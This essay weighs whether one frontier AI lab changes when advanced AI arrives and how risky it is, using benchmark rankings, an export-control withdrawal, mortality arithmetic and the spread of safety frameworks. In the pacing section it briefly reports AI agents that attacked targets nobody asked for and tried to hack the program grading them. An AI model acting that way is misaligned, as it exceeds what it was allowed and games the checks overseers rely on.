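The leading labs' models were very close together in 2026. In January OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 50 on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, against 49 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 48 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's report on the new version of the index. By February Anthropic's next model was first (The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). In June Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the tests and their weights, so scores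 from January can't be compared with scores from the summer.

On Epoch's index, Claude Fable 5 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in June, by 161 points to 160. ProPakistani reported that Anthropic had last led the index over a year earlier, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. A single point means little, since Epoch's range of uncertainty for GPT-5.2, which it scores at 152, runs from about 149 to 157. Some of the 17 changes may therefore be noise between models of about the same ability. But that would strengthen the case for substitution, because customers would have had more than one model of roughly the best quality to choose from. During the long period when Anthropic did not lead the index, other companies supplied the most capable public model.

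Anthropic has cited this closeness to explain why it doesn't stop by itself. A pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is", it wrote in a passage quoted by Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, but would not bring about the missing wider public deliberation. It also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. But if a pause by Anthropic would do little except change which company is in front, Anthropic can't claim that by continuing it brings cures much sooner.

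Test scores also measure only what models can do. A seven-week lead in capability could bring a drug to patients at most about seven weeks sooner, and perhaps less. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that drugs typically take seven to eight years to pass through the American or European approval system, and warned that AI would overload the system without reform. If promising drugs from several companies wait in the same queue, it matters less which company had the best model seven weeks earlier.

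### Models that Anthropic held back

Anthropic has withheld models while its rivals carried on, and these cases give more direct evidence of whether other labs would fill the gap. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had held back a model just before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and that this hurt it commercially. People who wanted a capable chatbot got one from OpenAI instead, so for the public the substitution was nearly complete. This was partly due to Amodei's own earlier work at OpenAI, where, according to Big Technology, he was a pioneer of GPT-3, the project from which ChatGPT grew.

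A more recent case is Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that this model could find software flaws without human help. At first the company let only its partners in Project Glasswing use it, to find and fix bugs. Epoch AI found that in June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 flaws of high or critical severity, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos.

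How much of that increase Anthropic can take credit for depends on how soon a rival would have had a comparable tool. By June, two months after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was one point behind Claude Fable 5 on Epoch's index, so Anthropic had no clear general lead. Those two months are only a rough guide to the delay, because a general index can hide a lead in finding software flaws, the skill that mattered here. If OpenAI had supplied an equivalent tool two months later, Anthropic's marginal effect would have been to find perhaps a thousand serious flaws two months sooner. That could be valuable, since an attacker with the same ability could exploit any unfixed flaw, but it is much less valuable than finding a thousand flaws that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

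The restriction had the opposite effect for people outside the programme. If a rival had released an equally capable model to everyone in May, those people would have got the rival's technology before Anthropic's.

### Eighteen days without Anthropic's best models

The American government forced a different kind of test on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers, including Americans, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explained in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Presumably it could not reliably sort its customers by nationality at such short notice.

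The department withdrew the restrictions in a letter dated 30 June, after what *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) called an 18-day standoff. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 by 1 July.

Economists call an event like this a natural experiment because something outside the researchers' control changes one thing, so they can compare before with after. The order had nothing to do with whether Anthropic's models were good or popular, so it shows fairly cleanly what happened when they disappeared. Anyone who needed a top model that month could use GPT-5.5 Pro, which was within a point of Fable 5, so the general capability of the best model on sale to the public fell only slightly.

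It is more doubtful that rivals could have served all of Anthropic's customers. Epoch AI reported that month that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. A rival with a nearly identical model but no spare computers can't quickly take on another company's customers, so rivals might have nearly matched the quality of Anthropic's service but replaced only part of its supply.

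Disclosures of software flaws reached a record in June, which overlapped with the withdrawal of Anthropic's newest models. That record doesn't settle whether the work went on well without them, because organisations usually announce a flaw after they have had time to fix it. Many of the flaws disclosed in June could have been found in April and May with Mythos Preview.

The episode also shows that a government can make a company withdraw a leading model in a day. Amodei's claim that nobody could enforce a slowdown was about authoritarian countries. An order from Washington doesn't reach Chinese companies, but it does reach every American frontier developer, and in Epoch's comparison the leading models since 2023 have all been American. The June order stopped customers from using two models but did not stop Anthropic from developing new ones, so it is far from proving that Washington could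 control the pace of frontier development.

The 18 days could mislead in either direction as evidence about a world in which Anthropic had never existed. They probably make Anthropic look harder to replace than it would have been, because rivals had no time to adjust. Without the company, its researchers would have worked elsewhere, its investors would have funded other companies, and the chips in its data centres would have run other companies' models, but none of this happened in June. Customers who expected Claude to come back also had little reason to rebuild their software around another model.

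The withdrawal may, however, make Anthropic look easier to replace than it was. The models that customers turned to in June came from companies that had spent five years competing with Anthropic, reading its research and sometimes hiring its staff. The withdrawal is therefore good evidence about which companies could fill a short gap, but much weaker evidence about which would be in business, or what they would offer, if Anthropic had never existed.

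### When rivals were scarcer

The premise that others will build advanced AI anyway had less support when people first relied on it. DeepMind's founders started their company in 2010, just as deep learning, the technique behind today's models, was beginning to work well. They could not have named several well-funded competitors about to build general-purpose AI. In 2015 Altman named only one competitor, Google, but by 2026 there were several.

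Altman wrote in his email that he thought his project could attract many of the top 50 or so people in the field, which counts against his premise. If hiring a few dozen researchers could give a new organisation a chance of beating Google, those researchers had considerable influence on how fast AI would develop. Had they all done something else, advanced AI would probably have taken longer to arrive. Altman may still have been right that someone would build it eventually, but in 2015 that could have meant many years later, and now it may mean a few weeks or months.

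Companies founded on this premise then helped to make it true. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Musk's lawyers write in the complaint that he had tried to stop the sale, and afterwards held a series of dinners to discuss how to counter Google. In court in April 2026, Musk said OpenAI existed because Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life (Fortune, 2026). As a litigant, Musk has an interest in presenting himself as the one who cared about safety, but Altman's email supports the claim that OpenAI began partly as an answer to Google. Seven people later left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and Musk started another AI company, xAI, which his lawyers say he made a public benefit corporation because of the existential threat from AI.

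Each new company gave the others another reason to believe that stopping alone was pointless. A founder can't fairly count rivals as substitutes if they wouldn't have existed without the founder's own company. If OpenAI had never started, Google would have had one fewer competitor, and perhaps several fewer without OpenAI's example to follow.

The evidence that Anthropic had this effect is thinner. Its split from OpenAI turned one frontier developer into two, and the new company attracted a great deal of money. Its annualised revenue rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July, when it was valued at $61 billion, according to Big Technology. But some of its investors would presumably have put their money into OpenAI or Google instead, and its founders might have made OpenAI stronger by staying. Epoch AI notes that capital spending by the largest cloud computing companies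 has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out. Anthropic was a small company at the time, so OpenAI seems more likely to have triggered the investment boom. Whether Anthropic has since sped up the whole field is a separate question about timing.

If Anthropic helped create its own rivals, it may be partly responsible for being easy to replace today. But because those rivals now exist, the objection applies more to the decision to found the lab than to the decision to keep running it.

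### Rivals that learn from the leaders

Distillation is a method of training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is usually much cheaper than working out how to get such answers from scratch. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of using their models in this way.

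Where developers use the leaders' models to help train their own, the gaps in the table partly depend on the leaders' work. An open-weight model that is four months behind may be that close only because its developer could query the leading model. If the leaders had never built their models, the follower might be a year or more behind where it is now, so the four-month gap doesn't measure how long the world would have waited without them.

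This is a good objection to the claim that authoritarian countries would simply keep going if the democracies stopped. The authoritarian countries would lose a source of training data as well as a competitor, and might slow down considerably. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that a single lab is replaceable. If Anthropic had never existed, a developer that wanted to distil a frontier model could have used OpenAI's or Google's. Distillation would make the world's progress depend on Anthropic only if followers could learn something from its models that they couldn't learn from the others.

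### Benefits that nobody has much reason to sell

The evidence from model rankings applies to products that companies compete to sell, such as coding assistants. Rivals have much less reason to copy work that makes no money. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei gave the example of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He said it had no commercial value for about the first four years that Anthropic worked on it. The company paid a team to do it anyway and published the results for others to use. A competitor that cared only about revenue would probably not have done this work, although universities and nonprofit institutes might have done some of it.

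Medicine for poor countries is a bigger case. In January Amodei credited the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the American government's programme against HIV, with helping to save tens of millions of lives in the developing world. Charities and governments had to pay for this because patients couldn't afford prices that would have attracted drug companies. Better AI may make it far cheaper to design a treatment for a neglected disease, but somebody still has to pay for the trials, manufacturing and delivery to rural clinics. Without that funding, the disease could go untreated whether there are four frontier labs or five.

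A lab could make a difference here if it paid for the trials itself or gave health programmes cheap access that its rivals refused. It gets no credit merely because its model can design the drug, since a foundation that wanted to treat the disease and had the money could buy the same design work from any company selling a good enough model at the time.

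## What one lab changes about when advanced AI arrives

If rivals would supply a cure only after a delay, a lab that supplies it first can take credit for saving the people who would have died in the meantime. The argument from benefits is strongest in this case, because it rests only on a difference that the lab makes.

Amodei's father had a rare illness for many years and died of it in 2006. Three or four years later, according to Fortune (2025), came a breakthrough that Big Technology reports turned the illness from 50% fatal to 95% curable. If the breakthrough had come a year sooner, about 45 more of every 100 patients treated in that year would have lived. Amodei told Big Technology that whoever found the cure saved many people "but could have saved even more".

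The discoverer's own contribution, like an AI lab's, is limited to the patients treated before another team would have found the same cure.

### What a month is worth

In his 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence, Bostrom puts deaths worldwide at 170,000 a day, or 5.1 million in a 30-day month. Advanced AI would not prevent all of them. If it eventually prevented half, which is an assumption and not a forecast, bringing it forward by one month would save about 2.55 million people. The table also shows seven weeks because the median record-setting model has led Epoch AI's index for about that long.

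| Arrival brought forward by | AI prevents 10% of deaths | AI prevents 50% | AI prevents 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 17,000 | 85,000 | 153,000 |
| 1 month | 510,000 | 2.55 million | 4.59 million |
| 7 weeks | 830,000 | 4.2 million | 7.5 million |

AI would take time to halve the death rate, but starting a month earlier would save the same total number of lives however long that takes. Suppose the number of deaths it prevents each month grows steadily for ten years until it reaches half of all deaths. Starting a month earlier puts the world one month further along throughout, which saves about 21,000 more people each month. Over 120 months, that adds up to the same 2.55 million.

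The real figure would probably be smaller. Many people who die are old, and someone who survives one disease may die of another a few years later unless AI also slows ageing. Every step from laboratory to clinic, including trials, approval and manufacture, also has to happen a month earlier. Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of human level would cut mortality quickly, because many new treatments need long trials and then time to reach people around the world.

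Even if rivals are only weeks behind, a lab that brought all of AI development forward by one day would save 85,000 people, assuming advanced AI would prevent half of all deaths. But it is hard to show that the lab moved the date at all, and that the benefit of the earlier date outweighed any danger added by the extra speed.

### How much risk a month is worth

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that if people could one day settle around other stars, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives, even on his most conservative estimate. He still concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while nobody can change the date of settlement by more than years or decades. Cutting the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, which is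 1% of a billion. By the same arithmetic, arriving one month earlier in a billion-year future would justify an extra risk of only about one in twelve billion.

Bostrom saw that the answer changes for someone whose obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway. They care whether people alive today survive long enough to enjoy the new technology, so they face a real tradeoff between speed and safety.

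His 2026 paper takes up this second view. The earlier comparison was between launching at once and never launching, and left out waiting. Bostrom now assumes the risk falls as safety work continues, and calculates what wait would maximize the life expectancy of people alive today. If the initial risk is low, they should usually launch at once. If it is higher, they should wait, though usually for less than ten years. The longest waits come when safety work advances fairly slowly. If it advances quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly advances at all, waiting achieves little.

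In a more detailed version of his analysis, Bostrom separates the time before human-level AI exists from any pause between building it and using it widely. He expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they have the actual system to study. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

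The simplest version of the model gives everyone a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, to match an average of 40 remaining years. If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, getting advanced AI a month earlier would then make up for about 0.18 percentage points of extra risk. But a 1 in 40 chance would mean some 200 million deaths a year, and the actual number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. Deaths are concentrated in old age, so a short delay would lead to fewer deaths than the average suggests. With the actual number of deaths, arriving a month earlier would make up for only about 0.05 points.

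Even that is about six million times more than the 2003 argument allows, and the difference comes almost entirely from whether future generations count. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, considers the 2026 paper a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent". Bostrom warned in a preface that he had not considered the question from the perspective of humanity's long-run survival, and that choosing the best date overall would mean taking other factors into account. He also found that old, ill or poor people have reason to want superintelligence sooner than young, comfortable people do, so no single date is best for everybody.

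The philosopher Toby Ord argues that whether it is good to speed up all of humanity's progress depends on what eventually ends humanity. If an outside event such as an asteroid strike would end it on a fixed date, reaching every stage a year earlier gives humanity an extra year at the most advanced stage. If humanity's own technology would end it, faster progress also brings the end forward, so humanity gains no extra year. AI could be the second kind of case, since whoever brings its cures forward by a month may also bring its dangers forward by a month.

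Each of these analyses concerns a choice for humanity. Bostrom's first paper weighs speed against survival when future generations count, and his second is about when to launch if only people now living count. Ord's is about whether faster progress of every kind is good. Clark (2026) summarised Bostrom's second paper in *Import AI 445* under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, but the "we" has to mean humanity. Bostrom points out that nobody has full control over when superintelligence arrives, and says that his results do not by themselves support any particular policy. A company that wants to use his results must first show how far it moves the date.

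### Whether Anthropic sped up the field

The best evidence that a small group can change when advanced AI arrives comes from before Anthropic existed. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but did little with it. In January 2020, Amodei and three other future founders of Anthropic were among the researchers who published the "scaling laws", which describe how predictably language models improve with more data and computing power. Amodei also led OpenAI's work on GPT-3, using 50% to 60% of the company's computing power, according to Big Technology. The model was about a hundred times the scale of its predecessor. Google and several Chinese companies made such models a top priority only after the success of ChatGPT, which grew out of GPT-3.

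Without the founders' work on very large language models at OpenAI, the field might have taken years longer to reach the same point. Critics of Anthropic often count this against the company, but work done at OpenAI is part of the founders' own record, not Anthropic's marginal effect. The founders had so much influence partly because few others were trying to build such large models. By the time Anthropic was selling its own, several companies were building them.

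Anthropic held back its first version of Claude in 2022 and released it to the public in 2023, once the gap with other public models had narrowed. Some people who spoke to Amodei believed that holding back was a lasting policy. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, understood that the company had committed not to advance the frontier. The pseudonymous writer Gwern talked with Amodei in October 2022 and understood that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones.

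In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as advancing the frontier. Critics accused the company of breaking a promise not to do that, or at least of letting its investors believe it had made one. Some employees replied that holding back had been a priority at the time but never an explicit commitment. This part of the dispute is about whether people can trust what Anthropic's leaders tell them. The effect on timing depends on whether Claude 3 made rivals move faster.

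Defenders of Claude 3's release thought it made little difference to when advanced AI would arrive. GPT-4 was already a year old, and Google had published test results for Gemini Ultra, a model of similar strength, so rivals learned little new from Claude 3. OpenAI could not release a better model sooner by skimping on training, so it could only have saved time elsewhere, such as on safety testing. Competition among several strong companies already gave each of them good reason to hurry. One defender guessed that what rivals learned from Claude 3 would have brought advanced AI forward by three months at most.

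If AI would eventually prevent half of all deaths, getting it three months sooner would save about 7.7 million lives. Someone who defended Anthropic mainly because of the cures should therefore have hoped that Claude 3 did speed up the field, and should have described three months as the best case rather than the effect "at worst". But both sides treated acceleration as a harm, and the defenders argued that Anthropic had caused very little of it.

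A lab's revenue can also affect when advanced AI arrives. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that revenue at frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of about eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. Companies use revenue to buy computing power, which they use to build better models that bring in more revenue.

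These figures overstate Anthropic's effect to the extent that its customers would otherwise have paid OpenAI or Google. A programmer who switches from another company's coding assistant adds nothing to the field's income, while one who had never paid for an assistant adds some but could have bought a rival's a few weeks later. Nobody has published an estimate of how Anthropic's sales divide between switchers and new customers, which would matter more than the growth rate for judging the company's effect.

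By November 2026 Amodei had accepted that a lab in front "accelerates the field", but he gave no estimate of how much. In a footnote to the same essay, he says that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz uses this against him, arguing that a lab that can raise standards from second place does not need to accelerate everyone by being first. Amodei would presumably answer that the extra influence is worth the extra speed. Faster progress would then be a drawback that Anthropic accepts for the sake of safety, rather than a benefit.

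### One lab's pace and the field's pace

The most detailed evidence about speed comes from METR, an independent group that tests AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times as fast or as high as 3 times. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, because Claude now does much of the research that improves Claude.

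The calculation relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, so Anthropic made roughly two years of progress at the old rate in a single year. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than other companies do.

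A company that doubles its own pace may bring advanced AI forward only slightly for everyone else. Suppose Anthropic's best model in December 2026 is as good as the one it would have had in December 2027 at its old pace. If OpenAI would release an equally good model in late January 2027, the world has gained about seven weeks rather than a year. The gain to the public depends on the lab's own pace, on how far behind the next company is, and on whether that company is hurrying because of the leader.

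Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, and that the main cause, at Anthropic and across the industry, was AI's growing ability to build its successors. If so, OpenAI would have been speeding up in 2026 even without Anthropic. METR's estimate therefore describes what is happening at Anthropic, and only part of that can be Anthropic's effect on the world.

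The lab's contribution also wouldn't necessarily grow if the acceleration compounded. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation of compounding progress leads to superintelligence within a year. If two companies followed the same accelerating path seven weeks apart, the gap in ability between their models would widen every month, but the follower would still reach each level seven weeks after the leader. The leader would have a larger effect on the date only if it could do something the follower couldn't copy, or if its lead let it buy computers that the follower needed.

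Anthropic evidently thinks it knows things its rivals don't. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Keeping the methods secret limits how much Anthropic speeds up the field. It also leaves outsiders little evidence for judging how far ahead the company is, and so how much sooner the public is getting anything because of it.

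Modelling of the next few years also suggests that a delay at one stage of a lab's work can have little effect on when advanced AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that delaying a large training run by six weeks, while other research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is somewhat low. Speeding up one stage presumably has a roughly similar effect, so a company that releases a model six weeks early has not necessarily brought forward cures, or anything else that depends on much later models, by six weeks.

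### When earlier arrival counts as a cost

Since September 2026, Amodei has wanted the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. He feared that the recent acceleration could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

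He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but this depends on how much researchers can learn from today's models about how dangerous behaviour arises and how to prevent it. He also wants the public to have more time to decide how to use the technology.

If AI would prevent half of all deaths, a year's delay would mean about 31 million more deaths, or 0.4% of the world's population. Counting only people now alive, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points, and a two-year delay if it cut the risk by more than about 0.8. The required reductions are larger in Bostrom's simple model, which assumes more deaths each year and that AI would prevent all of them. With an initial risk of 10%, a one-year delay would have to lower the risk by about 2.2 points in that model, and a two-year delay by about 4.5.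 Amodei's "greatly reduce" could meet these thresholds if it means something like cutting the risk in half.

On this reasoning, if Anthropic speeds up the field by a month, researchers now lose a month. Amodei cannot count that speedup as a benefit of having the company at the frontier while he asks governments to help reverse it. A critic could go further and say that Anthropic's success has used up some of the time Amodei now wants. Nobody knows even roughly how much, since that depends on the combined effects of Claude 3, the company's revenue and the other factors in the dispute over whether it sped up the field.

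Amodei has a consistent answer to the critic, which is that extra time in 2023, when researchers could learn little from models, was worth much less than extra time now. Bostrom similarly advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth." A lab might therefore have been right to hurry in the early years and be right to slow down now.

But this answer depends on the whole field slowing down. If Anthropic helped the field reach the dangerous stage sooner and its competitors then refuse to slow down, its early haste has only brought the danger closer. A single lab has much less control over an industry-wide pause than over its own releases. Bostrom warns that a pause could also go wrong by moving development to less scrupulous companies or countries, or by letting computers and methods keep improving so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends.

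In response to worries about patients, supporters of pacing say the delay would be short. Amodei says progress will still seem fast. Mowshowitz argues in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that most supporters want AI to progress at least as fast as their opponents imagine it will, and want only to avoid an explosive speedup. In November Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that such a rule would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months.

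If cures were delayed by the same amount, roughly 9 to 13 million more people would die. That is a great many people, even if the loss is small compared with the benefit of a large cut in the risk of extinction. Anyone who accepts a delay of several months for the sake of safety should also accept that bringing cures forward by a few weeks isn't a strong reason for a lab to take part, unless its taking part leaves the risk unchanged or lowers it.

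Some critics doubt that a short delay would be enough. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, which would probably require international coordination because America's lead over China is much shorter. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver should stop rather than just slow down. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, a ten-year delay would result in about 310 million more deaths. Counting only people now alive, the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by nearly four percentage points to prevent more deaths than it caused.

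## What one lab changes about the risk of catastrophe

A lab that brings cures forward by only a few weeks could still be worth having if it made a catastrophe less likely. In the earlier example with benefits of 100, cutting the risk by one percentage point was worth about nine times as much as getting advanced AI three months sooner. Amodei's case for Anthropic rests largely on this kind of effect. He wrote in November 2026 that the founders thought they could greatly reduce the risk from every company's models, and so leave the world safer than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist.

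He expected other companies to adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic published and to copy the practices that attracted good staff. He also expected governments to make better rules if someone in the industry told them frankly about the risks. Elsewhere, Anthropic has argued that safety research needs frontier models and that it matters who builds powerful AI first. Each of these arguments depends on what would have happened without Anthropic.

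### Safety research that needs frontier models

Anthropic also argued in 2023 that researchers must see how safety methods change as models grow, and that convincing evidence of danger in large models could only come from large models. It thought that too much caution would leave the most safety-minded researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

Without Anthropic, those researchers could have worked at OpenAI or Google, with the best models but less say over what to study, or outside the industry with much weaker models. Working outside the industry has become a better option since 2023, because open-weight models are now only about four months behind and outsiders can study the internals of a model nearly as good as the best. Amodei also wants AI companies to host embedded evaluators, outside experts with the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some.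 If other companies do the same, researchers won't need their own frontier lab to study a frontier model. Training a frontier model for an experiment will still cost far more than a university can pay.

The remaining benefit is research that Anthropic does and a rival with the same models would not. Its early, unprofitable work on interpretability is a good candidate, as are the filters it built to block content that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic switched the filters on in May 2025, and says in a post about its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) that some other companies now run similar ones against bioweapons. But those companies had their own reasons to do so. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) recounts that OpenAI had already found that one of its systems was "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological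 threats. OpenAI would probably have built some defence anyway, perhaps later or less thoroughly.

Anthropic says the hope that frontier models would yield convincing evidence of danger has mostly failed so far. Its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. A trial in a real laboratory was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models come out before such studies finish. Anthropic concluded that this uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act.

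Safety research can also make AI easier to sell. Anthropic described a dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method makes models more helpful, better behaved and more profitable. Anthropic maintained that it was real safety research, because later safety methods grew out of it. That may be true, but the method also helped turn language models into chatbots that millions of people wanted to use, which attracted more money to the AI race.

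Labs in a race may undo part of a safety improvement by going faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses human scientists. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure borrowed from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and the labs keep the same speed, the risk falls to 63%. But the labs then find it worth going faster, which brings the risk back up to 66%. In the cases Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain. The numbers are illustrative, but in this model a lab that gave its rivals better safety methods would still lower the risk.

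### The race to the top

A lab's safety research can make its rivals' models safer only if the rivals use it. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes from April 2023, Matuschak complained that the company had not explained why other labs would pay attention to its safety work, or how it would resist its own incentives to speed up.

Amodei's answer is the race to the top. He defines this as showing that responsible practices are possible and then using "market-like forces" to spread them, not as hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. His main example is recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of a practice it was known for. He asks each one who accepts to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in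 it. He has sometimes seen customers and journalists have the same effect.

This is a plausible way to influence a competitor, since AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But Amodei doesn't say what X was in any instance, or what the other companies did once they were interested. Mowshowitz calls the dynamic "cool" but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will cite X whether or not they care about it, which would give other companies a false idea of what recruits want.

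Competition for researchers should work best at spreading safety practices that are cheap and easy to see. A company that loses three good researchers because it has no published safety policy can write one in a few months. It is much less likely to delay a model for half a year to win them back, because it could lose customers, revenue and perhaps more researchers. Without Anthropic, some of the same people would have asked for these practices from inside OpenAI or Google. They would have had less bargaining power without a rival employer to go to, but more of them would have been working at those companies.

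### How safety frameworks spread

The best evidence for the race to the top comes from frontier safety frameworks, in which a company sets out how it will test its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon.

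Anthropic considers its policy's influence on other companies a success, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Williams and Freund, writing for the AI governance research group GovAI, say in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 companies have followed Anthropic, and that many of them modelled their frameworks on its policy.

The dates below come from METR, the British government and a list of forum posts, LessWrong's *Responsible Scaling Policies*.

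| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first framework |
| 27 October 2023 | The British government publishes a request to seven companies for their safety policies |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its framework |
| 21 May 2024 | At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promise to publish frameworks |
| August 2024 | METR compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
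| February 2025 | The Seoul promise falls due at a summit in Paris; Meta publishes on 3 February |
| March 2025 | METR counts twelve frameworks |

The table is consistent with the other companies following Anthropic's lead, but also with governments and outside experts pushing all the companies the same way. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) points out that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks may have developed in parallel with Anthropic's under similar regulatory pressure.

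The idea of such frameworks came from outside Anthropic. Its 2023 announcement credited the testing group ARC Evals, which later became METR, with originating the approach that inspired its policy. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also mentions emerging government policy and Paul Christiano, then a researcher working with ARC Evals. Without Anthropic, ARC Evals would still have had the idea and would have looked for another company to try it.

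Governments were active early. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) records that officials had asked seven companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, for their policies on nine subjects. The first was "responsible capability scaling", a phrase very close to the name of Anthropic's policy. The page appeared five weeks after that policy, but officials must have been preparing the request for some time, so the order of publication doesn't show who influenced whom.

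Most of the later adopters had a deadline. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains that the Seoul commitments, which 20 organisations eventually joined, required each signatory to publish a framework by the Paris summit. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks, over half of them in 2025. If Anthropic's example had been the main cause, the other frameworks would more likely have appeared gradually over the 15 months before 2025.

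A deadline was not always enough. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories, including the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, that had promised a framework but not published one. The government pressure may also have been partly due to Anthropic, since officials can more easily ask twenty companies for a document after one company has shown that such a document can be written. I read the dates differently for different adopters.

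OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no published deadline when they wrote their safety frameworks, so Anthropic's example probably influenced them most, and may have led them to produce their frameworks some months earlier. The Seoul summit probably influenced the other nine companies more than Anthropic's example did.

The frameworks also differ in substance. In December 2025, METR found that all twelve described safeguards for released models, but only nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and only eight (all but Amazon's, Cohere's, Naver's and xAI's) included conditions for halting development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the twelve between 8% and 35%, and found that a company could reach 52% by adopting the best practices already in use. The race had therefore left most companies far below their competitors' best practices. If Mowshowitz is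 right that Anthropic's own standards are also inadequate, matching them would not be enough.

A framework also lowers the risk only if it changes what the company does. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments, which found that companies did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models' parameters from theft. Customers and recruits can see a watermark but not whether a company has secured its servers.

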